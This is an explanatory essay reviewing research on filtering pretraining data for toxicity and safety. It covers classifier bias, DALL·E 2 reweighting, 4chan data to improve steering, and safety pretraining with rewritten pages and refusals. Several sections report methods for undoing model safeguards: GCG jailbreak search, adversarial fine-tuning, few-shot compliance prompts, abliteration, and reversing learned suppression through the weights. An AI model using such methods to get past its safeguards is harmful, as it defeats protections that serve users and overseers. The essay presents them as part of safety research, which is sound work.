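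The same bias can distort the measurement of toxicity. Perspective rated some continuations from Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model as probably toxic, and 30.2% of these contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the output with the highest toxicity scores from the strongly detoxified models to be harmless. They also found that filtering had made the models less toxic overall, but a developer who kept tightening the filter to lower Perspective's score might have ended up mostly removing mentions of gay people.

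### How OpenAI's image filter affected pictures of women

OpenAI had a similar problem with DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content before training. It first trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. To find more examples, staff labelled images the classifiers had flagged, which exposed false alarms, and images similar to those the classifiers tended to miss.

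OpenAI then set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that making a model forget something would be much harder than teaching it something new later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's content rules.

To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the filtered images and one on all of them. The filtered version produced less explicit and violent imagery. But given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men.

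OpenAI suggests two causes. Women appear in sexualised contexts online more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women, and the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two explanations. The filter reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%, confirming that it had affected women more. That lowers the ratio of "woman" to "man" by only about 9%, which seems too little to make nearly every generated chief executive male. Perhaps the filter removed particular kinds of pictures of women much more often than others, or perhaps the example was unusually bad. OpenAI doesn't say how many images it generated.

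OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, dogs make up only a third of the remaining images. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance.

A real dataset has too many categories to correct by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from each. Every remaining image *x* then received the weight

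*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the pet example, a dog picture gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and a cat picture gets 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes another model's internal activity as its input. A more powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule. It would then have given all the remaining images the same weight, because they had all passed the filter, and corrected nothing. A weak classifier detects only broad patterns, such as pictures of women becoming rarer, and raises the weight of those that are left.

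After reweighting, "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts that had earlier revealed bias. It would still generate more male than female chief executives, because reweighting restores the original balance of the data without improving on it. Reweighting also can't make up for the loss of every picture of a subject, such as breastfeeding, because it only gives more weight to images that survive the filter.

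### A 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit published in June 2026 by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while people use an AI system. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and the other, used for C4, of mostly sexual terms. The other two were classifiers, one from the developers of an open corpus called Dolma and the other HateBERT, which was trained on text from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model.

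The researchers took about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl and found 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They then looked for mentions of gender and region in those sentences and calculated how often each filter flagged sentences mentioning each group.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
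| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are better evidence of how the systems differ than of how much text a developer would lose. They don't show that the C4 list would remove three quarters of everything written about transgender people. The C4 list and the guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women considerably more often, while the slur list and the two trained classifiers showed little difference or flagged them slightly less often. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups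 too often.

In one extreme regional result from the audit, the C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. It is hard to tell whether general prejudice explains rates this high, because a batch of near-identical pornographic pages could produce them just as easily.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The true error rate is probably lower than these figures, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. There were also only two students, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

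The filters missed harmful text as well. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, MD-Judge flagged 2,948 for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups. Some of these may be false alarms, given how often the students disagreed with the guardrails.

### Would better classifiers solve the problem?

Welbl and colleagues suggest that less biased classifiers could reduce the harm to minorities, and OpenAI expected better filters to let it keep more of its images. Longpre and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for this. On C4, their Perspective classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed about as much text as the word list. Both filters reduced the model's ability to recognise toxicity by 1.8%, but the classifier reduced toxic output by 35% and the list by 26%. On the Pile, a more varied public corpus, the two filters had almost the same effect on the model, but the classifier kept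 81% of the text and the list only 71%.

The evidence on bias is less clear. HateBERT treats groups almost equally in the 2026 audit, but it flags so little that it would barely change a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the share of all mentions of named people in their sample that each filter removed, which better shows what a developer would lose. The C4 list removed 2.3% of the mentions of Western men and 4.2% of those of Western women. A Dolma classifier removed much less, 0.3% and 0.9%, but the relative gap between men and women was larger. Perspective came closest to treating them equally, at 0.11% and 0.13%, but it flagged less than a fifth as many sentences as the Dolma classifier.

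Some of the imbalance would remain even with a perfect classifier. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. If sexual material online mostly shows women, an accurate filter will still remove more material about women than about men, and the developer will need something like OpenAI's reweighting to correct the balance. Removing only the offending words instead of whole documents might also preserve some of the surrounding text.

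Better classifiers also can't prevent the decline that Longpre and colleagues measured in models' ability to recognise toxic text, and they could make it worse. In that experiment, the model that recognised toxicity best was trained on the largest proportion of toxic text. If models learn to recognise abuse partly from examples of it, a filter that removes more abuse leaves them with fewer examples, and the developer has to supply some later in training.

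## Adding 4chan posts to clean training text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with C4, a dataset already filtered to remove most offensive pages. They added posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum full of racist and abusive talk. The base models trained on the mixture wrote more toxic text. But after the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity, models trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone.

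Longpre and colleagues had found that filtering makes a model slightly worse at recognising toxic text. Li and colleagues asked whether it also makes a model harder to control. Earlier experiments had convinced them that post-training bypasses whatever produces toxic text inside a model without removing it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced one of their two tests, had found that models could still produce toxic text when prompted, even after further pretraining meant to make them less toxic. If the concept of toxicity stays in the model anyway, making it clearer might help developers find and suppress it.

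### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

A model's internal activity at any point in a text is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If toxicity has a direction, the model's activity lies further along it when the text is toxic. Steering pushes the activity in the opposite direction while the model writes.

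A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them can't all be at right angles. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for anatomy, pushing against toxicity also pushes against anatomy, and the model gets worse at writing about the body. Li and colleagues propose that this overlap is greater for concepts that are rare in the training data, which would make toxicity hard to suppress without harming other abilities in a model trained on filtered text.

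They call the overlap entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, written as a vector of length 1, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*.

The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If a feature has an entanglement of 0.8, steering it by 10 units also moves some other feature by 8. The definition uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

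Some entanglement is unavoidable. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, where *N* is larger than *M*, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

To see why, take the cosine for every ordered pair of features, including each feature with itself, and square it. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, these squares add up to at least *N*²/*M*. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, that is 144/4 = 36. The 12 pairings of a feature with itself contribute 12, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 pairs, an average of about 0.18 each. The largest squared cosine can't be below the average, so the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is at least √(24/132), or about 0.43.

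Li and colleagues describe 0.43 as the lowest possible average entanglement, but the formula only gives a minimum for the largest value. A single feature can have lower entanglement if other features are closer together. For example, three evenly spaced directions in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5, and moving two of them closer together lowers the entanglement of the third. A developer who plans to steer against toxicity would want toxicity to be the feature with lower entanglement.

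To test whether rarity causes entanglement, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model whose internal activity had only four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources, each cycling through the same four symbols by its own rule. They counted each source's four possible sequences as separate features, which gives the 12 features in the example above. They varied how much data one source contributed and trained the model ten times on each mixture. As the rare features' data increased, their entanglement fell, but only to close to the average for the others, around 0.8, which is still almost twice the theoretical minimum. The experiment supports the idea that rarity makes entanglement worse, though toxicity is a much broader concept than a repeated sequence of symbols.

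### What the 4chan posts changed inside the model

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an openly documented design with about a billion weights. Li and colleagues used the same amount of clean C4 text in every mixture and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%. This increased the training data from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

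The posts did little harm to general ability. The average score on eight standard tests was 52% without 4chan and 51% with the largest amount. Among models compared after the same number of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% when it made up 20% of the data. The models also got steadily better at judging whether a statement was toxic as the share of 4chan grew. Unlike Longpre and colleagues, the researchers used only four examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, so the benefit doesn't depend on thousands of labelled examples.

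Li and colleagues used linear probes to test how clearly the models represented toxicity. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan were on average about one percentage point more accurate than those on the C4 model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). The number of unusually accurate heads also rose, which matters more for steering because the researchers steered only 30 heads. However, the p-value overstates the evidence about 4chan data in general, because the test compared heads in just two models and heads in the same model aren't independent.

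The probes also don't measure entanglement. A concept can be easy to detect and still overlap with others, and Li and colleagues say the number of features in a real model is hard to estimate. They showed that rarity increases entanglement in a toy model and that 4chan posts make toxicity easier to detect in Olmo-1B, but not directly that toxicity became less entangled in Olmo-1B.

### Steering, prompting and further training

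Li and colleagues steered the models at three strengths and also tried other ways of reducing toxicity. They had each model continue 3,000 ToxiGen prompts and used Perspective to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of ordinary web text, to see how much its general language ability had declined. Lower is better for both numbers.

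| Treatment | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
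| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Before steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the C4 model, at almost the same loss. The stronger settings are harder to compare because they did more damage to the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced its toxicity to 2.6 but raised its perplexity by 84%. It is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss, where the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity of 8.2 (loss 2.85) and the C4 model with strong steering had a toxicity of 19.8 (loss 2.88).

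The proposed mechanism doesn't easily explain the extra damage, since pushing against a less entangled concept should do less harm. The damage may be greater because the same setting produces a larger push in a model with a stronger toxicity signal. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model did lose less fluency for each point of toxicity removed, as the mechanism predicts.

The results on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic continuations, are less favourable. At a similar loss, the 4chan model scored 14.3 with medium steering and the C4 model scored 13.3 with strong steering, so the 4chan model no longer had an advantage. It was still ahead with gentler steering, scoring 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model scored 20.4 at a loss of 2.72. If the researchers took their steering directions from the ToxiGen probes, that could help explain why steering worked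 so much better on ToxiGen.

Preference training, which developers use routinely, gives better evidence that the effect extends beyond steering. It trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which barely helped the C4 model on ToxiGen but lowered the 4chan model's score to 27.5. The difference was even larger on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where the 4chan model scored 13.0 after DPO and the C4 model scored 29.7, with almost no difference in loss. Even the prompt asking for respectful text cut the 4chan model's score there from 46.1 to 24.8, while it had practically no effect on the C4 model's score.

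After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the 4chan model was only 1.7 points less toxic than the C4 model on ToxiGen and 2.2 points less toxic on the other test. Perhaps a clear concept of toxicity helps less with this method because the training data contains only answers to copy and no bad answers to avoid.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance, and strong steering also left the 4chan model much less fluent.

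### How much bad text, and in how large a model?

Adding more 4chan data helps only up to a point. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below the C4 model's. With preference training, the ToxiGen score was best at 15%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment, and say that 25% is far more than they would recommend. They don't explain why toxicity increased again, and the entanglement account doesn't obviously predict it.

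The experiment covered one forum, one model size and one automatic measure of toxicity. Abuse is much more concentrated on 4chan than in most of what web filters remove, so the results don't show that a developer should keep all the pages that C4's word list discards. Perspective is biased towards rating mentions of minorities as toxic, and ToxiGen's prompts are about minorities, so a model could improve its score by changing the subject. Human raters could have checked whether this happened.

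The models were also trained on very little text by current standards. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering a model towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through its training, although the model could express anger earlier. A model trained on C4 for much longer might therefore become easier to steer without 4chan data.

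The number of toxic examples may matter more than their share of the data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied simple facts, such as which city is a country's capital. A model with about a billion weights represented a type of fact along a consistent direction once the names involved had appeared together around 4,000 times, and larger models needed only 1,000 to 2,000. The timing of these appearances in training didn't matter. Toxicity is not a fact of this kind, but if the same is true of it, a large filtered corpus may already contain so much toxic text that adding 4chan would achieve very little. The 10% mixture held roughly two billion tokens of 4chan. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would include as much toxic text if only about one token in 10,000 were toxic, and few filters remove enough to get below that rate.

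Keeping bad text may also harm general ability less as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions, using a sample of 670 million tokens. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually predicted good text best when trained on the raw version, while a model with 15 million weights did better on most of the filtered ones. But the filters were for quality and language, and the experiment measured prediction, so it doesn't show whether larger models also become easier to make polite.

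A developer who releases the base model gets the toxicity without the benefit. Steering has the same problem in an open-weight model, because users can switch it off. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether fine-tuning on harmless data undoes the effect of preference training. Filtering remains the better choice for a base model that will be used as it is. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small models, found that dropping the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced bias. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences was equally harmful to performance but did not reduce bias as much.

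### Later tests of the same idea

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts in a harmful way. The study isn't a replication, because the other models trained on harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger and on examples of refusals, rather than simply on raw abuse. It supports teaching a model about harmful material, but it doesn't show that unedited 4chan posts are a good way to do it. It also offers some support for the proposed mechanism, since linear probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models trained on the rewritten and labelled material from the start of pretraining.

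In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) obtained results that favour filtering over preference training. They trained models of up to a billion weights on web text, with and without a toxicity filter, and replaced what the filter removed with clean text. For each prompt, they recorded the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for their billion-weight Pythia model was 0.585 without any safeguard, 0.437 with preference training alone and 0.375 with filtering alone.

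However, they did not apply preference training to the filtered model, which is the combination that did badly for Li and colleagues. They also used the same classifier to filter the data and score the output, which gives the filter an advantage. The two experiments are compatible if filtering lowers toxicity at first but leaves less for later training to improve.

Coalson and colleagues got a much better result by keeping the toxic text and training against it. They estimated which tokens in the training data contributed most to a model's toxicity. They then trained a new model normally on all the other tokens, but penalised it for giving the selected tokens a high probability. With no more than 2% of tokens selected, the toxicity score fell to 0.118, although perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2.

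The penalised model still represented toxicity. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in its activity that separated toxic from harmless prompts, and tried steering the model both ways along it. Pushing an ordinary model along the corresponding direction made its output more toxic. The same push had no effect on the penalised model, but pushing it the opposite way raised toxicity to the maximum of 1.0. The penalised model had apparently learned to suppress toxic text, and anyone with access to its weights could reverse the suppression.

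### A faint concept compared with a missing one

The C4 model had a concept of toxicity, though a weak one. Li and colleagues call C4 only "almost" non-toxic. Among the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, they counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the model with 4chan. Strong steering also halved the C4 model's toxicity, which could hardly have happened without such a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) claims that no steering method can work on a concept that a model doesn't represent.

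So the experiment compares a model that has a faint concept of toxicity with one that has a clear concept, and toxicity was easier to suppress in the second. This is evidence against removing most examples of a bad behaviour and then relying on later training to control what remains. It doesn't show how a model with no concept of toxicity would behave. Such a model would have no concept to steer against, but it might also produce less abuse, at least until a user included some in the prompt.

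Li and colleagues also measured how little toxic text the models wrote, but a model can score well on this measure by writing bland text. They didn't test whether the models could explain why a racist argument is wrong or recognise a coded slur. The 4chan model might do better at both because it recognised toxic statements well, but forum abuse contains few good rebuttals to learn from.

The result may also apply only to tendencies such as rudeness, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect it doesn't extend to precise knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that its models could learn to refuse medical questions because the words were unfamiliar, whereas abuse consists largely of words a model has already seen in harmless text.

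## Removing, rewriting or answering unsafe web pages

A developer can have a language model rewrite a harmful page to explain what is wrong with its contents, or turn it into an example of a good refusal, instead of deleting the page or training on it unchanged. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried both on models with 1.7 billion weights. They also trained a model on only the safest pages, and after harmless fine-tuning it complied with more harmful requests than a model trained on all the pages. This is the most direct evidence that sheltering a model from harmful pages can backfire, as one would expect from Wu's comparison with raising a child.

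### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

The models shared the design of SmolLM2, a small open model. Their training text came mostly from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with some mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. Maini and colleagues wrote a harmfulness scale that scores each page by its most harmful part.

| Score | Typical content | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
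| 0 | No swearing, violence, adult themes or mention of crime | None, page kept |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rewritten page |
| 2 | Minor insults, passing mentions of politics or religion | Rewritten page |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm | Rewritten page |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to crime | Refusal dialogue and moral lesson |
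| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts | Refusal dialogue and moral lesson |

The standard for a 0 is very strict. A page can fail it for containing the word "damn", and a sober history of the Holocaust would presumably score well above 0. Keeping only pages that score 0 is therefore closer to removing whole subjects than to removing propaganda, because the filter discards condemnations of violence along with violent content. Most of the pages still scored 0, because FineWeb-Edu had already favoured educational text. Even the experiment's "raw" data were therefore much cleaner than the open web.

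GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored a sample of pages. To score the full corpus, the researchers used Qwen 2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, and a smaller classifier trained on 10,000 scored examples. They took the higher of the two scores for each page, which catches more unsafe pages but also wrongly flags more safe ones.

Some of the models the researchers tried for scoring pages were very bad at it. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", apparently because the article opened with a joke about the sun. A smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a 3 for "illegal activity". The researchers didn't use either model to score the corpus, but they did use Llama 3.1-8B to rewrite it.

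### Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons

Llama produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. The researchers gave it twelve prompts, which asked for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a chat between friends, typically for pupils aged about 11 to 14. Llama had to keep the original ideas, explain why any sensitive ones were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read out of context. Early prompts asked for a careful summary, which led models to skip important details. The researchers got better results by asking for a teacher's script and adding that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing".

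In the main example, the original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes three Black victims, two hanging and one lying on the ground, and says such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history, often connected to racism.

The conversation excerpt in the paper keeps the moral but omits most of the facts, including Duluth, the year and the souvenirs, which are the page's best evidence of how widely people accepted lynching. The child also mistakenly describes people hanging from trees. The caption doesn't mention trees, and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post.

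Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful, such as help with fraud or harassment. The assistant declines without judging the user, explains the problem and suggests an alternative if there is a sensible one. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles like those on an educational website or an ethics blog, which the researchers call moral education.

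### Warning tags and guided decoding

Another option is to leave harmful text in the data and label it. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained models on text marked as good or bad, then asked them for the good kind. According to Maini and colleagues, this made models with around 100 million weights less toxic than fine-tuning did.

Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, so that it made up about 5% of the text, and never put it in safe ones. Because the tag can come at any point in an unsafe passage, the model has to keep estimating whether the text is unsafe in order to predict it. If the model is well calibrated, then before it has seen any tags

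P(next token is the tag) ≈ 0.05 × P(the text is unsafe).

The researchers used this estimate to guide the model's writing. The program extends several candidate continuations at once. At each step it discards the half most likely to be followed by a warning tag, and from the rest it keeps those with the highest probability as text under the model. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 3% and 4%, the program drops the last two, even if they are the most probable as text.

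This method compares candidates only with one another, so it keeps half of them even if all are harmful. It also takes more computation than ordinary text generation and, like steering, offers little protection in an open-weight model.

### Attack success after harmless fine-tuning

After pretraining, the researchers post-trained each model on ordinary conversations and examples of refusals, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This second step is called benign fine-tuning because the data are harmless, but it can still weaken safety training. Finally, they sent each model harmful requests from four standard collections and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that received a harmful answer. Answers that only discussed the harmful act or were too vague to be useful didn't count.

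The table also shows the models' average score on nine general tests and their score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | General tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
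| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – | – |
| + moral education | 23.0% or 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| + warning tags and guided decoding | 8.3% | – | – |

Maini and colleagues give the figure for moral education as 20.0% in their text and 23.0% in two charts. The charts are probably right. Either way, they are wrong to credit moral education with the largest gain, since it lowered the rate by at most 5.1 points, while refusals lowered it by 8.5 and rewritten pages by 10.2. These figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper. The abstracts of that version and the one published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, both give the same starting rate and a final rate of 8.4%.

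The paper also gives results for three of the models at earlier stages.

| Model | Base model | After safety training | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewritten pages, refusals and moral education | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same with tags and guided decoding | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues call the increase after training on mathematics problems "marginal" for the safety-pretrained models, but without guided decoding the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. Every model returned most of the way to its rate as a base model, though this comparison is rough because the base models had to continue unfinished harmful texts while the later ones answered requests. Changing the pretraining data lowered the rate the models moved back towards, but it didn't make the safety training last.

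The tags also worked much better when the model learned them in pretraining. The attack success rate after the mathematics was then around 8%, compared with around 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning. They probably used guided decoding in both cases, and if so, that alone can't explain the lower rate.

### Why did training on the safest pages make things worse?

Training on the safest pages instead of the raw data raised the attack success rate by five points. Maini and colleagues argue that a model never exposed to unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But post-training included harmful requests with suitable refusals, so their explanation has to be that a model with little background knowledge of harm learns refusals more superficially and loses them more easily. This is plausible and fits the 4chan experiment, in which later training reduced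 toxicity more in models that had been trained on some abuse.

Some other explanations look unlikely. The filtered model wasn't weaker in general, since its average on the nine tests was within 0.1 points of the raw model's. The two models had the same post-training, so that can't explain the gap either. And the filtered model doesn't seem to have trained on less text. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) lists the released versions of both models with "600B" in their names, presumably for 600 billion training tokens.

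If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the filtered model must have trained more on the data that remained. Perhaps it trained on the remaining web pages more often, or mathematics and code made up a larger share of its training. Either could affect how well safety training holds up. The effect should be modest because most pages scored 0, but the paper's results can't rule it out. The researchers could have checked by removing the same number of harmless pages at random and training another model on the rest.

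The filter's strictness is a bigger problem for their explanation. The raw model may have held up better because it had read news reports about fraud and advice for victims of abuse, most of which the filter would have removed. If so, models need text *about* harm, and a developer could safely delete actual hate speech and criminal instructions. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on everything except the pages scoring 4 or 5, which would have tested this.

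The five-point difference could also be partly noise. The chart has no error bars, and the paper reports a single result for each mixture of data. With 1,000 test requests, sampling alone would give the difference a standard error of about two points, and two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance. Repeating the training is expensive, since Sam and colleagues later needed 32 high-end chips for six or seven days to train each model of the same size. Chance is much less likely to explain the drop from 43.8% to 25.1% when the model trained on rewritten pages and refusals.

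The five-point gap appeared after a particular amount of fine-tuning on a single mathematics dataset. Maini and colleagues report that all the models were almost perfectly safe before that fine-tuning. A company that serves its own model without fine-tuning it would probably never notice the gap. The gap matters more for open-weight models, which many people fine-tune for harmless purposes.

Lack of exposure may well be part of the explanation, but this experiment can't distinguish its effect from that of a narrower corpus or from chance. The experiment better supports a weaker claim, that removing every page with any hint of harm didn't make the model harder to misuse.

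### Attacks on the same models by another team

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models, one trained on the raw data and one on filtered data. They used adversarial fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on data chosen to undo a safeguard, with five passes over 3,900 harmful requests and compliant answers. They also tried few-shot prompts, which show the model several examples of an assistant complying before the real request. They tested each attack on 250 other requests, and GPT-4o graded whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would have been of any use.

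The filtered model did worse than the raw model after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics but was slightly more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning, so it is hard to claim that filtering weakens a model against fine-tuning in general. The filtered model was also much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts.

The few-shot result is better evidence that sheltering did harm. It also fits the view of O'Brien and colleagues that filtering can't reliably prevent a propensity such as complying with requests. A few examples in a prompt may be enough to bring it out. However, circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, did defend the filtered model effectively in these tests. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that models this small may not be a good guide to much larger ones.

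Agnihotri and colleagues tried to remove the models' ability to refuse by editing their internal activity. The model with the full combination of methods lost the least of that ability.

### When should a model read the rewritten pages?

Sam and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, tested whether it helps to train models on safe pages first. They trained each model on only safe pages for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of its 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten pages and refusals. They trained another model on only safe pages throughout. They repeated the experiment with and without warning tags, and tested the models as base models, after safety training, and again after training on the mathematics problems.

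With ordinary decoding, the base models that started on the new material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model that never received it was the least safe. The ranking was similar after safety training. After the mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best. With guided decoding, including the tagged material from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

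Guided decoding gave a different result against GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks. Models that started on the new material 20% or 60% of the way through training resisted this attack much better than models that had it from the start or never had it. With ordinary decoding, the timing made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model absorbs lessons about safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language and general knowledge. Their design can't separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts later also reads less of the new material. They reply, fairly, that safety didn't increase steadily with the amount, but the best amount could lie in the middle, as it did for 4chan posts. Their error bars reflect repeated sampling from the same models, so they don't show how much results might vary between training runs.

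The study can't confirm the five-point increase either, because it had no model trained on raw data. Training on safe pages plus lessons about harm gave better results than training on safe pages alone, but the study didn't test whether safe pages alone were worse than the original corpus.

### Does rewriting solve the problem of ignorance?

Rewriting is an appealing compromise because a model can learn what lynching was from a text that condemns it. It also produced the largest drop in attack success of any step before the tags. But Llama had already been through safety training, and the new model read 100 billion tokens of Llama's careful prose, so some of the drop may have come from imitating a cautious assistant rather than from the restored knowledge. Researchers could test this by having Llama rewrite the same amount of harmless text in the same style and training a model on that.

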